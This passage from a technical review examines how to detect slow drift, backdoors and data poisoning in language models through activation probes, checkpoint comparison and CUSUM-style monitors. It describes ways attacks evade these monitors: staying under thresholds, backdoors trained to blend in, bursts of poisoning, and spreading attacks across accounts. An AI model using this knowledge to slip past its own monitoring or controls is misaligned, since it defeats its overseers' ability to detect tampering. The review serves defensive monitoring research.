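| 0 | None | 0.3 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 4.4-fold | 1.3 | 22 |
| 0.99 | 14-fold | 4.2 | 230 |

A bias of 0.3 is hard to detect among honest gradients, while one of 4.2 is a clear outlier. To keep the bias at 0.3 after averaging, attackers would have to reduce the original bias to 0.07 with a momentum of 0.9, or to 0.02 with a momentum of 0.99. Momentum therefore limits their influence even if the server never identifies them.

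Karimireddy and colleagues proved that training converges again when the server applies a suitable robust rule to these averages. Longer training runs need longer averaging, so a fixed momentum of 0.9 would reduce the error without removing it. They also trained an image classifier with 25 workers, five of them attackers in most tests. Without momentum, an attack coordinated over rounds significantly reduced the classifier's accuracy under every robust rule they tried. Adding momentum generally improved accuracy under all of the rules.

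The guarantee depends on contributors keeping fixed identities. If different workers could be bad in each round, the lower bound would apply to every rule, with or without memory. Registering participants in advance can prevent this in distributed training, but much of a language model's training text comes from web pages by unregistered authors. A company that lets customers fine-tune a model through their accounts can track contributors more easily, as long as one attacker can't open many accounts.

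The theory also assumes that honest workers draw their data from the same source. An honest worker with only medical text will produce gradients that consistently differ from everyone else's, and momentum will make that worker stand out too.

### Which checkpoint to compare with

The theorem is about gradients, so it can't be used to work out how much change an activation monitor would miss. But a defender who compares checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, also has to choose between remembering and forgetting. The defender can run the same prompts through two checkpoints and measure how much the activations have changed.

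Suppose that ordinary training moves the average activation along some direction by a random amount between checkpoints, with a standard deviation of 1, and that an attack adds 0.2 each time. Between consecutive checkpoints, the attack causes a shift of only 0.2 standard deviations. After 100 checkpoints, it has added 20 relative to the first checkpoint, while the random movement has a standard deviation of 10, so the shift is two standard deviations. After 400 checkpoints, it is four.

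Comparing neighbouring checkpoints uses the same information as comparing the first checkpoint with the last, because the differences between neighbours add up to the total difference. The defender loses the evidence of slow drift only by judging each difference separately and then discarding it.

An early reference has to predate the tampering, and a company that downloads a pretrained model can't easily confirm that it does. Harmless training also moves activations, often steadily in one direction, so the defender needs to know how far a clean run of similar length would have moved them.

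### Why old probes stop working

A fixed probe is another kind of early reference, but it can become less sensitive to the property it measures. A probe that points from the average activation on safe prompts to the average on harmful ones measures the full separation between the two groups. If training rotates the direction of that separation by an angle θ and changes nothing else, the probe measures only cos θ of it, which is 87% at 30 degrees, 50% at 60 degrees and nothing at 90 degrees.

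When a feature's direction in activation space rotates slowly, the loss between consecutive checkpoints can greatly understate the total loss. If the direction turns by one degree between checkpoints, a probe fitted at one checkpoint loses only 0.015% of the separation by the next. After 90 turns the same way in the same plane, the original probe has lost all of the separation, although compounding the loss per checkpoint would suggest that 98.6% remains.

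How quickly this happens in practice varies a lot. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each: a chat model, and a reasoning model trained on a stronger model's outputs. The direction the probes track had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, yet their AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe prompts that share alarming words.

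For the reasoning models, rotation alone would have left 82% to 86% of the separation, but the probes kept 88% to 98%. Part of the separation they kept may have come from sensitivity to wording. On another dataset, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) reports that probes on small models decayed much faster, falling to near chance within 1,500 further training steps. A linear map with an added constant, fitted without labels to activations from before and after the extra training, restored the probes in all nine cases, so the information was still there. A pure rotation recovered only about half of the lost performance.

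The property a probe detects also matters. In Duan's tests, AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in 57% of cases for probes that detected personal information, 36% for harmfulness and 8% for refusal. The refusal probes used XSTest, as Tsatsos did, so the two studies conflict less than they first appear to. However, *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports an 8.1-point drop on XSTest for Qwen2.5-7B after fine-tuning on just 256 examples of refusals.

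Like Dingeto, Duan repaired old probes by using unlabelled text to map the new activations back onto the old ones. This worked in all 111 cases that needed repair. It is an easy fix for harmless drift, but it could also hide an attack. If tampering has shifted the activations for ordinary text by a constant amount, a map with a constant term will subtract that shift. A defender should therefore measure how far the activations have moved before realigning them.

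A fixed probe is especially unreliable if training uses its score as a target. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) fine-tunes models to lower probe scores for harmfulness and dishonesty, and warns that a fixed probe's score can fall while the bad behaviour continues. It also tests probes that continue training as the model changes and probes that are retrained from scratch after each update. New probes need trustworthy labels, or they can learn to treat the attacker's changes as normal.

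### What fine-tuning does to activations

*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) presents the most relevant monitor for this kind of change. The monitor is designed to detect emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow subject, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave harmfully on unrelated questions. It compares every checkpoint with the model before fine-tuning.

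It extends persona vectors, a 2025 method that finds directions in activation space associated with character traits and tracks a model's movement along them. Nghiem and colleagues used seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence.

1. For each trait, they ran the original model on 30 questions, with five system prompts that encouraged the trait and five that discouraged it. The difference between the two average activations gave the trait's direction.
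2. Every ten training steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model, averaged the activations at the end of the prompts, and measured how far this average had moved along each direction.
3. A regression model, fitted on earlier fine-tuning runs, turned the seven movements into a predicted rate of misaligned answers. The monitor raised an alarm if the prediction exceeded 6%.

The test used four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and three fine-tuning datasets that the monitor had not seen. The monitor missed 1.8% of the 217 dangerous checkpoints and flagged 2.0% of the 251 safe ones. In 20 of the 24 runs that became dangerous, it raised the alarm at or before the measured change in behaviour.

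How far the activations moved was not enough on its own to identify a misaligned model. On two of the models, fine-tuning on harmless mathematics moved the activations in almost the same direction as fine-tuning on bad medical advice, though less far. In two runs on Llama 3.1 8B, the activations moved equally far along the main direction of drift, but one model gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time and the other 29.2%. The monitor had to use all seven movements to distinguish these two runs.

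The monitor compares activations with those of the original model, so a slower run that ended at the same activations would get the same final score. But the main runs lasted only about 120 steps, and nobody was trying to evade the monitor. The main experiments trained small add-ons to the weights. When Nghiem and colleagues trained all the weights instead, the distance moved levelled off within ten steps, so it no longer indicated how far the misalignment had progressed. They expect operators to recalibrate the monitor when the model, the training method or the length of training changes.

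Activations can also reveal a change that is not visible in the model's answers. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned two models on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful. In Llama 3.1 8B, the activations and answers changed together as that share increased. In Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before answering, the activations changed steadily, but the answers barely changed until 90% of the advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, its answers also became steadily worse.

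A company that tested only the reasoning version could therefore have missed a large change. Kaplan varied the amount of harmful data rather than the speed of training, so the experiment doesn't show that slow changes are harder to detect. It does support reading activations as well as answers, and testing answers with reasoning both on and off.

Kaplan's method for judging answers would also be useful for comparing checkpoints. It first compares two samples of answers from the same model, which shows how much apparent drift is noise. Kaplan also found that averaging over many kinds of behaviour could hide a change in one or two of them. In a preliminary test, the overall score across seven kinds didn't change, although two had clearly shifted.

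### Traces that a defender can read

Nghiem and colleagues chose their seven traits in advance. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) instead tried to discover what a model had learned without knowing what to look for. They studied 33 models, each fine-tuned for a narrow purpose, such as believing false facts about baking or giving risky financial advice. They trained 20 of these themselves and took the other 13 from earlier research.

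Researchers ran 10,000 web texts through each model before and after fine-tuning on an unrelated topic, and averaged the change in activations at each of the first five tokens. They then translated the average change into words, and added it to the model's activations to exaggerate its effect. For a model trained on false baking facts, the words included "Culinary", and adding the change made the model write about cakes.

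An AI agent given these results and up to five exchanges with the models identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. The best agent without the results did so for 39%, even with 50 exchanges.

In a smaller test, Minder and colleagues compared the fine-tuned models with much earlier versions, from before any chat training. The agent did about as well as it had earlier, even though the difference now included all of the chat training. This is encouraging for a defender whose only trusted copy is old.

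But the method depends on the fine-tuning data having a common theme. Adding one unrelated text for every ten fine-tuning texts weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts of each, the agents could no longer reliably identify even the broad purpose. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no readable trace.

The mix of training data matters more for slow drift than the number of training steps. An attack that contributes only a small share of a large, varied dataset resembles the tests with mixed data, where the traces were weak. The other data can also weaken what the model learns from the attacker's data. In one of the three models tested, mixing removed the traces but also made the model less likely to accept the false facts. This second effect was much smaller in the other two models.

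### Backdoors stay quiet until the trigger appears

Comparing checkpoints on neutral prompts may not reveal a backdoor, because the prompts don't contain its trigger. Defenders can look for backdoors in the training data or wait for unusual activations when the model is in use.

A defender can look for poisoned training examples by running the data through the model and checking whether examples with the same label form separate clusters. Poisoned examples may form their own cluster because the model classifies them by the trigger rather than by their ordinary content. *Secure Transfer Learning* (2025) found a clear boundary between poisoned and clean images when the whole network was trained on the poisoned data. When only the last three layers were trained, many clean images became indistinguishable from poisoned ones. A company that trains only the last layers of a downloaded model therefore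 can't rely on this method.

Clustering can defeat gradual poisoning if the defender keeps all the data. Suppose an attacker spreads 100 poisoned examples over 100 batches. If the defender checks each batch and then deletes it, each check would include about one poisoned example, which is too few to form a cluster, whereas keeping the batches would let the defender cluster all 100 together.

Detectors that monitor a model in use don't depend on how the backdoor got there. For example, Chaudhary and Barez's SafetyNet detectors look for outliers among the model's attention patterns and activations. But their high accuracy was measured only on cases in which the trigger was present, and an alarm from any one detector counted as a success. A system that raised an alarm on every input would score 100% by that measure. The AUROC of the combined detectors, which also takes harmless cases into account,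 was between 0.66 and 0.87.

Some backdoors are trained to blend in with normal activations. In one such test on Llama 3 8B, the share of triggered cases caught by an autoencoder fell from 100% to 17%. Mahalanobis distance still caught all of them, and its AUROC stayed at 0.89. Using several kinds of detector therefore helped, although the test didn't include a backdoor trained to evade every detector at once.

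*STAR* monitors output probabilities instead of activations, and covers backdoors that an attacker places in the prompt without changing the model's weights. For each token of the model's reasoning, it computes

s = log(probability given the prompt) − log(probability without the prompt).

A high value means that the prompt made an otherwise unlikely token likely. The detector then adds up s − 2 with a CUSUM and raises an alarm above 8.5. A token that the prompt makes 1,000 times more likely adds 4.9, so two in a row raise the alarm. If the prompt makes tokens less than about seven times more likely on average, the total tends to fall back to zero.

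In most tests on the two smallest models, the detector's AUROC was close to 1. It was lower in some tests on larger models and in some where the attack was adapted to the detector. The researchers argue that evading the detector makes the attack fail, and attack success did usually drop sharply. But in one adapted test on Qwen3 32B, attack success rose slightly while the detector caught only 25% of attacks at a 5% false positive rate. The researchers expect the method to work on trained-in backdoors too, but haven't tested it on any.

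### A theoretical limit on inspection

No inspection is guaranteed to find every backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved this for classifiers under standard cryptographic assumptions. In the paper's setting, the attacker trains the model for a customer and keeps a secret key, which they can use to change any input slightly so that the classifier gives whatever answer they want.

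They proved two versions of the result, which differ in what the inspector can examine:

- **Black-box inspection:** The inspector can query the model but can't look inside it. If secure digital signatures exist, an attacker can put a backdoor in any classifier such that no efficient algorithm can find even one input on which the original and backdoored versions differ.
- **White-box inspection:** The inspector has the complete model and its training data. For two simple kinds of model, no efficient algorithm can distinguish a backdoored model from a clean one. One kind uses random Fourier features, and the other is a random network with a single hidden layer. The proofs assume that certain problems, related to lattices and to finding hidden structure in random data, are too hard for any efficient algorithm.

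The white-box result doesn't cover large language models, though nobody has proved them safe from such backdoors. It also concerns an attacker who carries out the training. An attacker who can only supply poisoned data has much less control, and Goldwasser and colleagues think poisoning would probably leave detectable signs.

The white-box theorem also doesn't rule out detecting an attack by monitoring activations while the model is in use. The theorem's inspector receives the model but no input containing the trigger, whereas a monitor that reads activations during an attack does receive such an input. However, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the activations will look unusual.

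Goldwasser and colleagues discuss defences that don't require finding the backdoor. A customer could demand proof that the trainer followed the agreed procedure, including its random choices, but this would add a lot of computation. Adding random noise to inputs can disrupt a backdoor if the customer knows how large the attacker's changes to those inputs might be. Further training is less dependable, because the backdoors in the black-box result can remain after it.

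### Does gradual insertion help after training ends?

A defender who inspects only the finished model has no record of how quickly it changed. Changing the model gradually can therefore make the attack harder to detect at that stage only if it produces a different model than a sudden change would.

There is little direct evidence on whether a model can be changed over many training steps without detection. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, lists gradual poisoning over several rounds of learning as a subject for future research. The closest experiments, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), varied when and how densely poisoned data appeared during pretraining.

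How well the backdoor worked depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. The researchers suspect that the number of training steps that include poisoned examples also matters. In one test, they took copies of a model from three points in pretraining and trained each on batches containing only poisoned examples. After four batches, all three had learned the backdoor well, regardless of how much clean data they had processed before the test.

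Five poisoned batches in a run of about 143,000 were enough to leave a partly working backdoor, and clean training afterwards weakened the backdoor only slowly. An attacker may therefore not need slow drift, and a defender who watches only for gradual change could miss a short burst of poisoning.

These experiments measured whether the backdoor worked and didn't test whether activation monitors could find it. But they give defenders a reason to keep intermediate checkpoints. The poisoning also disrupted the model's behaviour on text that resembled the trigger, and this side effect faded quickly during clean training. An inspector could still see it in a checkpoint from soon after the poisoning, but might never see it in the finished model.

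## What would a monitor robust to slow drift require?

A defender who keeps old checkpoints can measure how far a model has drifted in total, and a monitor of live conversations needs a similar record. It should compare activations with a reference that users can't change, add up evidence over both short and long periods, and work alongside checks that don't read activations. This takes little extra computation. The main drawbacks are false alarms, the need for staff to review them, and keeping user information for longer. No published test appears to cover a monitor with all of these features, so support for each comes from theory and from experiments with parts of the design.

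### A fixed reference beside the moving one

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) recommends a rolling reference, a baseline that follows recent traffic, for long deployments because harmless traffic changes. A rolling reference is safer if the operator also keeps a fixed reference and limits how far the rolling one can move from it.

Suppose the alarm threshold is 3 standard deviations above the moving baseline, and the baseline can't move more than 1 standard deviation from the fixed reference without someone's approval. The average score then crosses the threshold by the time it is 4 standard deviations above the reference, however slowly it rises. The drawback is that someone has to investigate whenever legitimate traffic pushes the baseline to its limit.

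A model update changes the activations a given text produces, so the operator should store the reference conversations themselves and recompute their activations after each update. Few people should be able to edit the stored set, since one of the attackers Shire and Kim considered has inside access to it.

The reference should also resemble real traffic. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set thresholds for a 5% false positive rate using 200 curated instructions, then applied them to real users' prompts. One detector, which compares a prompt's activations with stored harmless and malicious examples, flagged 12% to 27% of the users' harmless prompts, depending on the model. Resetting the threshold on real prompts lowered this to 3% to 5%. But on Llama 2, where the original threshold had flagged almost a quarter of harmless prompts, the reset also cut the average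 detection rate from 97% to 57%.

A larger reference helps too. Leong monitored the scores of safety classifiers that read the text of a message, rather than probes inside a model. In one test, 30% of the messages eventually came from a harmful set. With a reference of 100 scores, the change was detected in four of ten streams, and with 500 scores, it was detected in all ten.

### Detectors at several timescales

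No single CUSUM detects both large and small shifts quickly, but an operator can run several and divide the false-alarm allowance among them. The average time to a false alarm grows roughly exponentially with the alarm level, so dividing the allowance equally among m detectors raises each alarm level by only about log m, which is 0.7 for two detectors and 3.0 for 20.

*E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) proves a version of this result that doesn't require independent readings. Each detector tracks a quantity M. If nothing has changed, the average value of M when the detector stops can't exceed the average number of readings up to that point. Raising the alarm when M reaches γ therefore guarantees an average of at least γ readings between false alarms. The average of m such quantities has the same property, and it reaches γ by the time any one of them reaches mγ. On a logarithmic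 scale, mγ is higher than γ by log m.

Their method also lets the operator define normal as a range, such as any average score below a chosen limit, so that small harmless changes don't count as evidence. The review *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) explains that the number of detectors needed depends on the alarm level and on how far the possible changes lie from normal.

The extra log m matters little for shifts that a detector finds quickly, but more for the very small shifts that a covert attacker would choose. The largest total shift that such an attacker can accumulate grows with the square root of γ, so dividing the allowance equally between two detectors can raise that total by about 40%. An unequal division avoids most of this increase. The table compares three arrangements, each with one false alarm per 10,000 independent readings overall. The "fast" CUSUM is tuned to a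 shift of 1 standard deviation and the "slow" one to 0.033.

| Arrangement | Delay, shift of 1 | Delay, shift of 0.1 | Delay, shift of 0.033 | Largest accumulated shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow detector only | 66 | 710 | 2,330 | 77 |
| Both, allowance split equally | 16 | 900 | 3,210 | 110 |
| Both, 10% to fast and 90% to slow | 20 | 740 | 2,450 | 81 |

With the unequal split, the pair detects a large shift in less than a third of the time and loses only about 5% on the smallest shift.

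Leong's simulations support using a detector with a long memory. A share of the messages in each stream had scores typical of harmful text, and the detectors had to flag the change in the stream as a whole. A test on the latest 100 messages detected 80% of the changes only when the share was at least 20%. CUSUM and an exponentially weighted average needed a share of only 4%, although at that level they took over 900 messages to detect the change. At 12%, CUSUM took 88 messages on average, while the 100-message test took 1,421 and found only 55% of the changes. Leong drew the scores from a bell curve and started every detector at the moment of the change, so detection would probably be harder in real traffic.

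Running many detectors doesn't help if they all cover only recent messages. Leong also tried 50 tests in parallel, one starting at each new message, which raised the alarm threshold from log 20 to log 1,000. Together they covered only the latest 50 messages. When the change was gradual, they did much worse than the 100-message test on two of the four classifiers.

### How many false alarms can reviewers handle?

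If false alarms occur at a constant rate, a CUSUM set to one false alarm per 100,000 tokens flags 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 9.5%, of harmless 10,000-token conversations.

The next table shows how different settings would affect a service with a million such conversations a day, assuming that a reviewer spends five minutes on each alarm and can review 72 a day. The last column gives the delay, in independent tokens, for a CUSUM tuned to a shift of 0.1.

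| Tokens between false alarms | Harmless conversations flagged | Alarms per day | Reviewers needed | Delay for a shift of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 95,000 | 1,320 | 1,050 |
| 1 million | 1.0% | 10,000 | 138 | 1,500 |
| 10 million | 0.1% | 1,000 | 14 | 1,960 |
| 1 billion | 0.001% | 10 | 1 | 2,890 |

Making false alarms 100 times rarer, from one per 100,000 tokens to one per 10 million, less than doubles the delay. Even at the lower rate, most alarms would still be false. If 100 conversations a day are attacks and the monitor catches 80, reviewers will see more than 12 false alarms for each real one. A language model can do the first review, as in existing two-stage systems, but the system will then miss any attack the model dismisses.

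Extra review capacity can sometimes improve detection greatly. In one case, Tehabsim and colleagues found that allowing a false positive rate of 7.6% instead of 5.4% increased detection of one kind of attack from 11% to 100%, because the scores of those attacks were bunched just below the original threshold.

Operators have to measure these rates on their own traffic. When Leong mixed harmless text from five sources, including code and creative writing, the false alarm rate of a test on recent scores rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting the threshold on the mixture brought it down to 2.6%. CUSUM raised a false alarm on every stream in one run, but in another its false alarm rate rose only from 6.1% to 6.6%. Leong could not reconcile the two results.

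### Directions tied to harm

Tests for any difference from normal are prone to false alarms, so *Test for non-negligible adverse shifts* (2021) proposes instead testing whether new data are worse than the reference. For an activation monitor, this means tracking whether activations move along directions linked to harm in labelled examples.

Tehabsim and colleagues compared four detectors that read a model's internals. With thresholds set for a 1% false positive rate, a linear probe trained on labelled prompts had the best average detection rate on three of the four models. On those three, it detected only 29% to 42% of attacks, although AUROCs were mostly around 0.9.

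The probe missed every attack from one family, which adds an optimised string of text to a request, on all of the models. An operator therefore needs general anomaly scores as well, but can give them a smaller share of the false-alarm allowance. A detector with a tenth of the allowance needs an alarm level about 2.3 higher than it would with all of it.

A monitor can also cover gaps by reading several layers, which adds little overhead. Liu and colleagues' multi-layer detector for prompts drops redundant layers, has fewer than 5 million parameters and adds about 50 milliseconds of latency.

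### Memory across turns and sessions

A monitor that resets at every turn loses the evidence from earlier turns. CUSUM can run across a whole conversation by storing one number between turns. If the monitor also stores the first turn's activation, it can measure total displacement.

Many conversations are too short even for this. If neighbouring tokens have a correlation of 0.9, a 10,000-token conversation carries as much information as about 530 independent tokens, well short of the 1,960 in the table. Conversations also vary ordinarily from one to the next, and if that variation has a standard deviation of 0.3, even a very long conversation isn't enough to detect an offset of 0.1 reliably.

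A monitor with memory across sessions avoids this problem by treating each session's average as one reading. The offset is then a third of a standard deviation. A CUSUM tuned to that shift, with one false alarm per 10,000 sessions, would detect it after about 96 sessions.

This calculation assumes that a user's harmless sessions vary independently. Someone who always discusses the same sensitive subject could have a higher average without doing anything wrong, so the operator would have to adjust for subject. At three sessions a day, about 10% of ordinary users would also cause a false alarm each year, which is a good reason for an alarm to lead to a review instead of an automatic suspension.

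Privacy may rule out this kind of memory for some services. The operator can store a running total without storing any text, but that total is still a judgement about a person based on private conversations. An operator that deleted the total after 90 days would still have time to detect the offset in this example for a user with three sessions a day. An attacker who opens new accounts would escape this tracking.

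### Testing batches of traffic

Pooling traffic from many users can reveal an attack spread over many accounts. *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* (ICML 2026) describes a test of whether the activations for a batch of prompts come from the same distribution as an attack-free reference. The test needs no examples of attacks, and it returns an anomaly score and the features of the activations that account for the difference. On a dataset of jailbreaks for Llama 3, it detected attacks significantly better than standard two-sample tests.

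The difficulty is dilution by harmless prompts. Suppose a share ε of the prompts in a batch of n are attacks, each shifted by μ standard deviations along a known direction. The batch average then differs from normal by

ε × μ × √n

standard deviations of its ordinary variation. If 1% of prompts are attacks with a shift of 3, a difference of three standard deviations requires 10,000 prompts. If only 0.1% are attacks, it requires a million. A test that sums the evidence over 4,096 directions, without knowing which one matters, would need about 30 times as many prompts in each case. An adaptive test tries to reduce this penalty by finding the relevant features itself.

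Leong ran a two-sample test on the classifiers' internal representations. It detected each of the 120 changes within the first batch of 100 messages, but these batches were undiluted, with every message drawn from the shifted set. The test's false alarm rate was between 0% and 10%, depending on the classifier.

A batch alarm doesn't identify which prompts are attacks. The operator can rank individual prompts by the features the test found, which works well when each attack stands out. In the batch of 10,000, a threshold of 3 standard deviations would select about 50 of the 100 attacks and 13 harmless prompts. If each attack shifts the activation by only 0.5 standard deviations, the test needs 360,000 prompts to detect the attacks. About 97% of the highest-scoring 1% of prompts would then be harmless.

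The alarm doesn't show that anyone is attacking, either. The ICML paper found that jailbreaks and harmless prompts both divide into direct requests and prompts with elaborate scaffolding. So a rise in harmless prompts with elaborate scaffolding might also set off the test.

### Limits on retraining

If the monitor learns from live traffic, the operator should cap how much any one source contributes, because the attacker's share of the data limits how far poisoning can move an average. If one account supplies 1,000 of the 3,000 conversations in a subject's baseline, a cap of ten per account cuts that account's share from a third to 0.5%, and the attacker would need 100 accounts to get back to a third. The cap must apply within each baseline, not just across the whole service.

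A cap on shares is not enough, because a small change in the training examples can have large and uneven effects. One detector compares inputs with 1,600 stored examples. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of these with examples of the optimised-string attack. On Llama 3, detection of that attack rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other 11 kinds fell from 79% to 73%. On Mistral, the same replacement slightly reduced detection of that attack and cut the average for the others from 47% to 10%.

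Even a replacement meant to help the detector can weaken it, so an operator should test every retrained monitor on a stored collection of attacks, check each type separately, and keep the old version if detection of any type falls too far. This procedure slows adaptation to real changes in traffic, and it can't reveal weaker detection of attack types missing from the collection.

### Checks that do not rely on activations

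Some attacks, such as the optimised-string attack that escaped the linear probe, are easier to detect in the text than in the activations. At the same 1% setting, a simple check for improbable stretches of text in a prompt caught all the optimised-string attacks on three models and a quarter of them on the fourth. It did poorly on attacks in fluent language, so it can't replace the probe.

A second classifier can catch attacks designed to defeat the first. Leong examined 49 harmful texts that an optimisation method had altered until one safety classifier scored them as safe. Comparing that classifier's scores with a second classifier's exposed between 76% and 94% of the texts, depending on the second classifier. The protection was weaker when the optimisation targeted both classifiers at once. In a test with two closely related classifiers, both scored 11 of 20 texts as safe after the optimisation,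 although some had a safe score from at least one classifier before it began.

A language model used as the reviewer can also fail to return a score. Leong limited three reasoning models to 16 tokens each, and none returned a valid score in 100 attempts, because their hidden reasoning used up the limit. Software that replaces an empty reply with a default score would treat the text as reviewed. Operators should treat a missing score as a monitor failure and track how many occur.

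An operator can also limit harm without detecting anything. For example, a daily spending limit on an agent that makes payments caps the daily loss from many small overpayments. But such limits work only where the operator can measure the harm, which is harder when the harm comes from dangerous information.

### Measuring the greatest undetected effect

Ordinary accuracy figures are misleading when an attacker adapts to the monitor. If the attacker knows the threshold and always stays below it, every monitor has a detection rate of zero. *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) proposes a better measure. It plots the greatest change an undetected attacker can cause per unit of time against the average time between false alarms. A monitor is better if it allows less change at the same false alarm rate.

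Their attacker knows the model of the physical system, the statistical test and the threshold, and designs a new attack for each threshold. They used this measure to compare tests that judge each reading separately with CUSUM, which also takes past readings into account.

Memory helps because it reduces the total error an attacker can introduce without raising an alarm. Suppose an attacker controls a reading completely. With a threshold of 3 on single readings, they can falsify every reading by 3, for a total of 300 over 100 readings. With a CUSUM that subtracts 0.5 from each error, sums the results and raises an alarm above 5, they can falsify each reading by 0.5, plus a further 5 shared across all the readings, for a total of 55.

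Urbina and colleagues found this advantage in a water-treatment testbed, in data from a large working water facility, and in a simulated power grid. In the testbed, attackers falsified the water level in a tank to make it overflow. CUSUM prevented spills while raising a false alarm every 170 minutes on average. A test without memory prevented spills only at thresholds so low that it raised false alarms frequently. The attack-free recording lasted eight hours, so the 170-minute average is based on only about three false alarms.

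The one exception was in the power-grid simulation, where the test without memory did better at very low thresholds. At those thresholds, false alarms came every two or three seconds, too often for any operator to use such a setting.

They also found that a better model of normal behaviour slowed the attack but did not stop it. When attackers tried to make the water dangerously acidic, the best model delayed them for over five minutes, while a simpler one delayed them for less than three. If a monitor only limits the rate of harm, someone therefore has to intervene before the total harm becomes serious.

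This measure needs some changes for language models, because a user can influence activations only through text, whereas the attackers in the water tests could set a sensor reading exactly. Urbina and colleagues describe a similar limitation for attackers who control a pump instead of a sensor and so can't fully predict the resulting readings. Testers can therefore report only the greatest effect they caused, and a more skilled attacker might cause a larger one.

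Noise also means a user can't be certain of avoiding an alarm. A practical alternative is to report the average harm done before the first alarm, which is close to the total damage that Ramtin and colleagues calculate. The harm should be measured in a unit that suits the application, such as money lost or the number of dangerous questions answered in full.

### Testing the effect of speed

A test of slow drift should change the speed of an attack and as little else as possible. Leong made a limited comparison of this kind by raising the share of harmful messages in a stream over either 50 or 200 messages. The average detection delay increased from 94 messages to 210 when the rise was slower, and the detector missed one of the ten slower changes. However, only the share of harmful messages changed gradually, and each harmful message was fully harmful from the start.

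A fuller test for an activation monitor would work as follows.

1. **Fix the end state.** Each set of attacks should finish with the same request and equally harmful answers, and the experimenters should measure how much the final activations differ.
2. **Vary the speed widely.** The set should include an abrupt version and several slower ones, with the same number of turns after each attack reaches its end state. Without this last condition, some versions give the monitor more time to detect the final level.
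3. **Match the harmless conversations.** They should come from real users and cover the same lengths and subjects as the attacks, including emotional and philosophical ones, in which models drift without an attack.
4. **Tell the testers how the monitor works.** They should know the scores, references and thresholds, and should adapt their attacks whenever a threshold changes.
5. **Report the results at realistic false alarm rates.** These should include the detection rate for each kind of attack and speed, the harm done before the alarm, and the greatest undetected effect at several settings.

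If the monitor misses the abrupt version as often as the slow ones, adding memory may not help.

Such a test would have to be fairly large. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 90% detection rate from an 80% one, experimenters would need about 200 attacks at each speed. To show with 95% confidence that false alarms are no more frequent than one per 10 million tokens, they would need about 30 million harmless tokens without an alarm, or 3,000 conversations of 10,000 tokens each. These conversations must be separate from the ones used to set the threshold.
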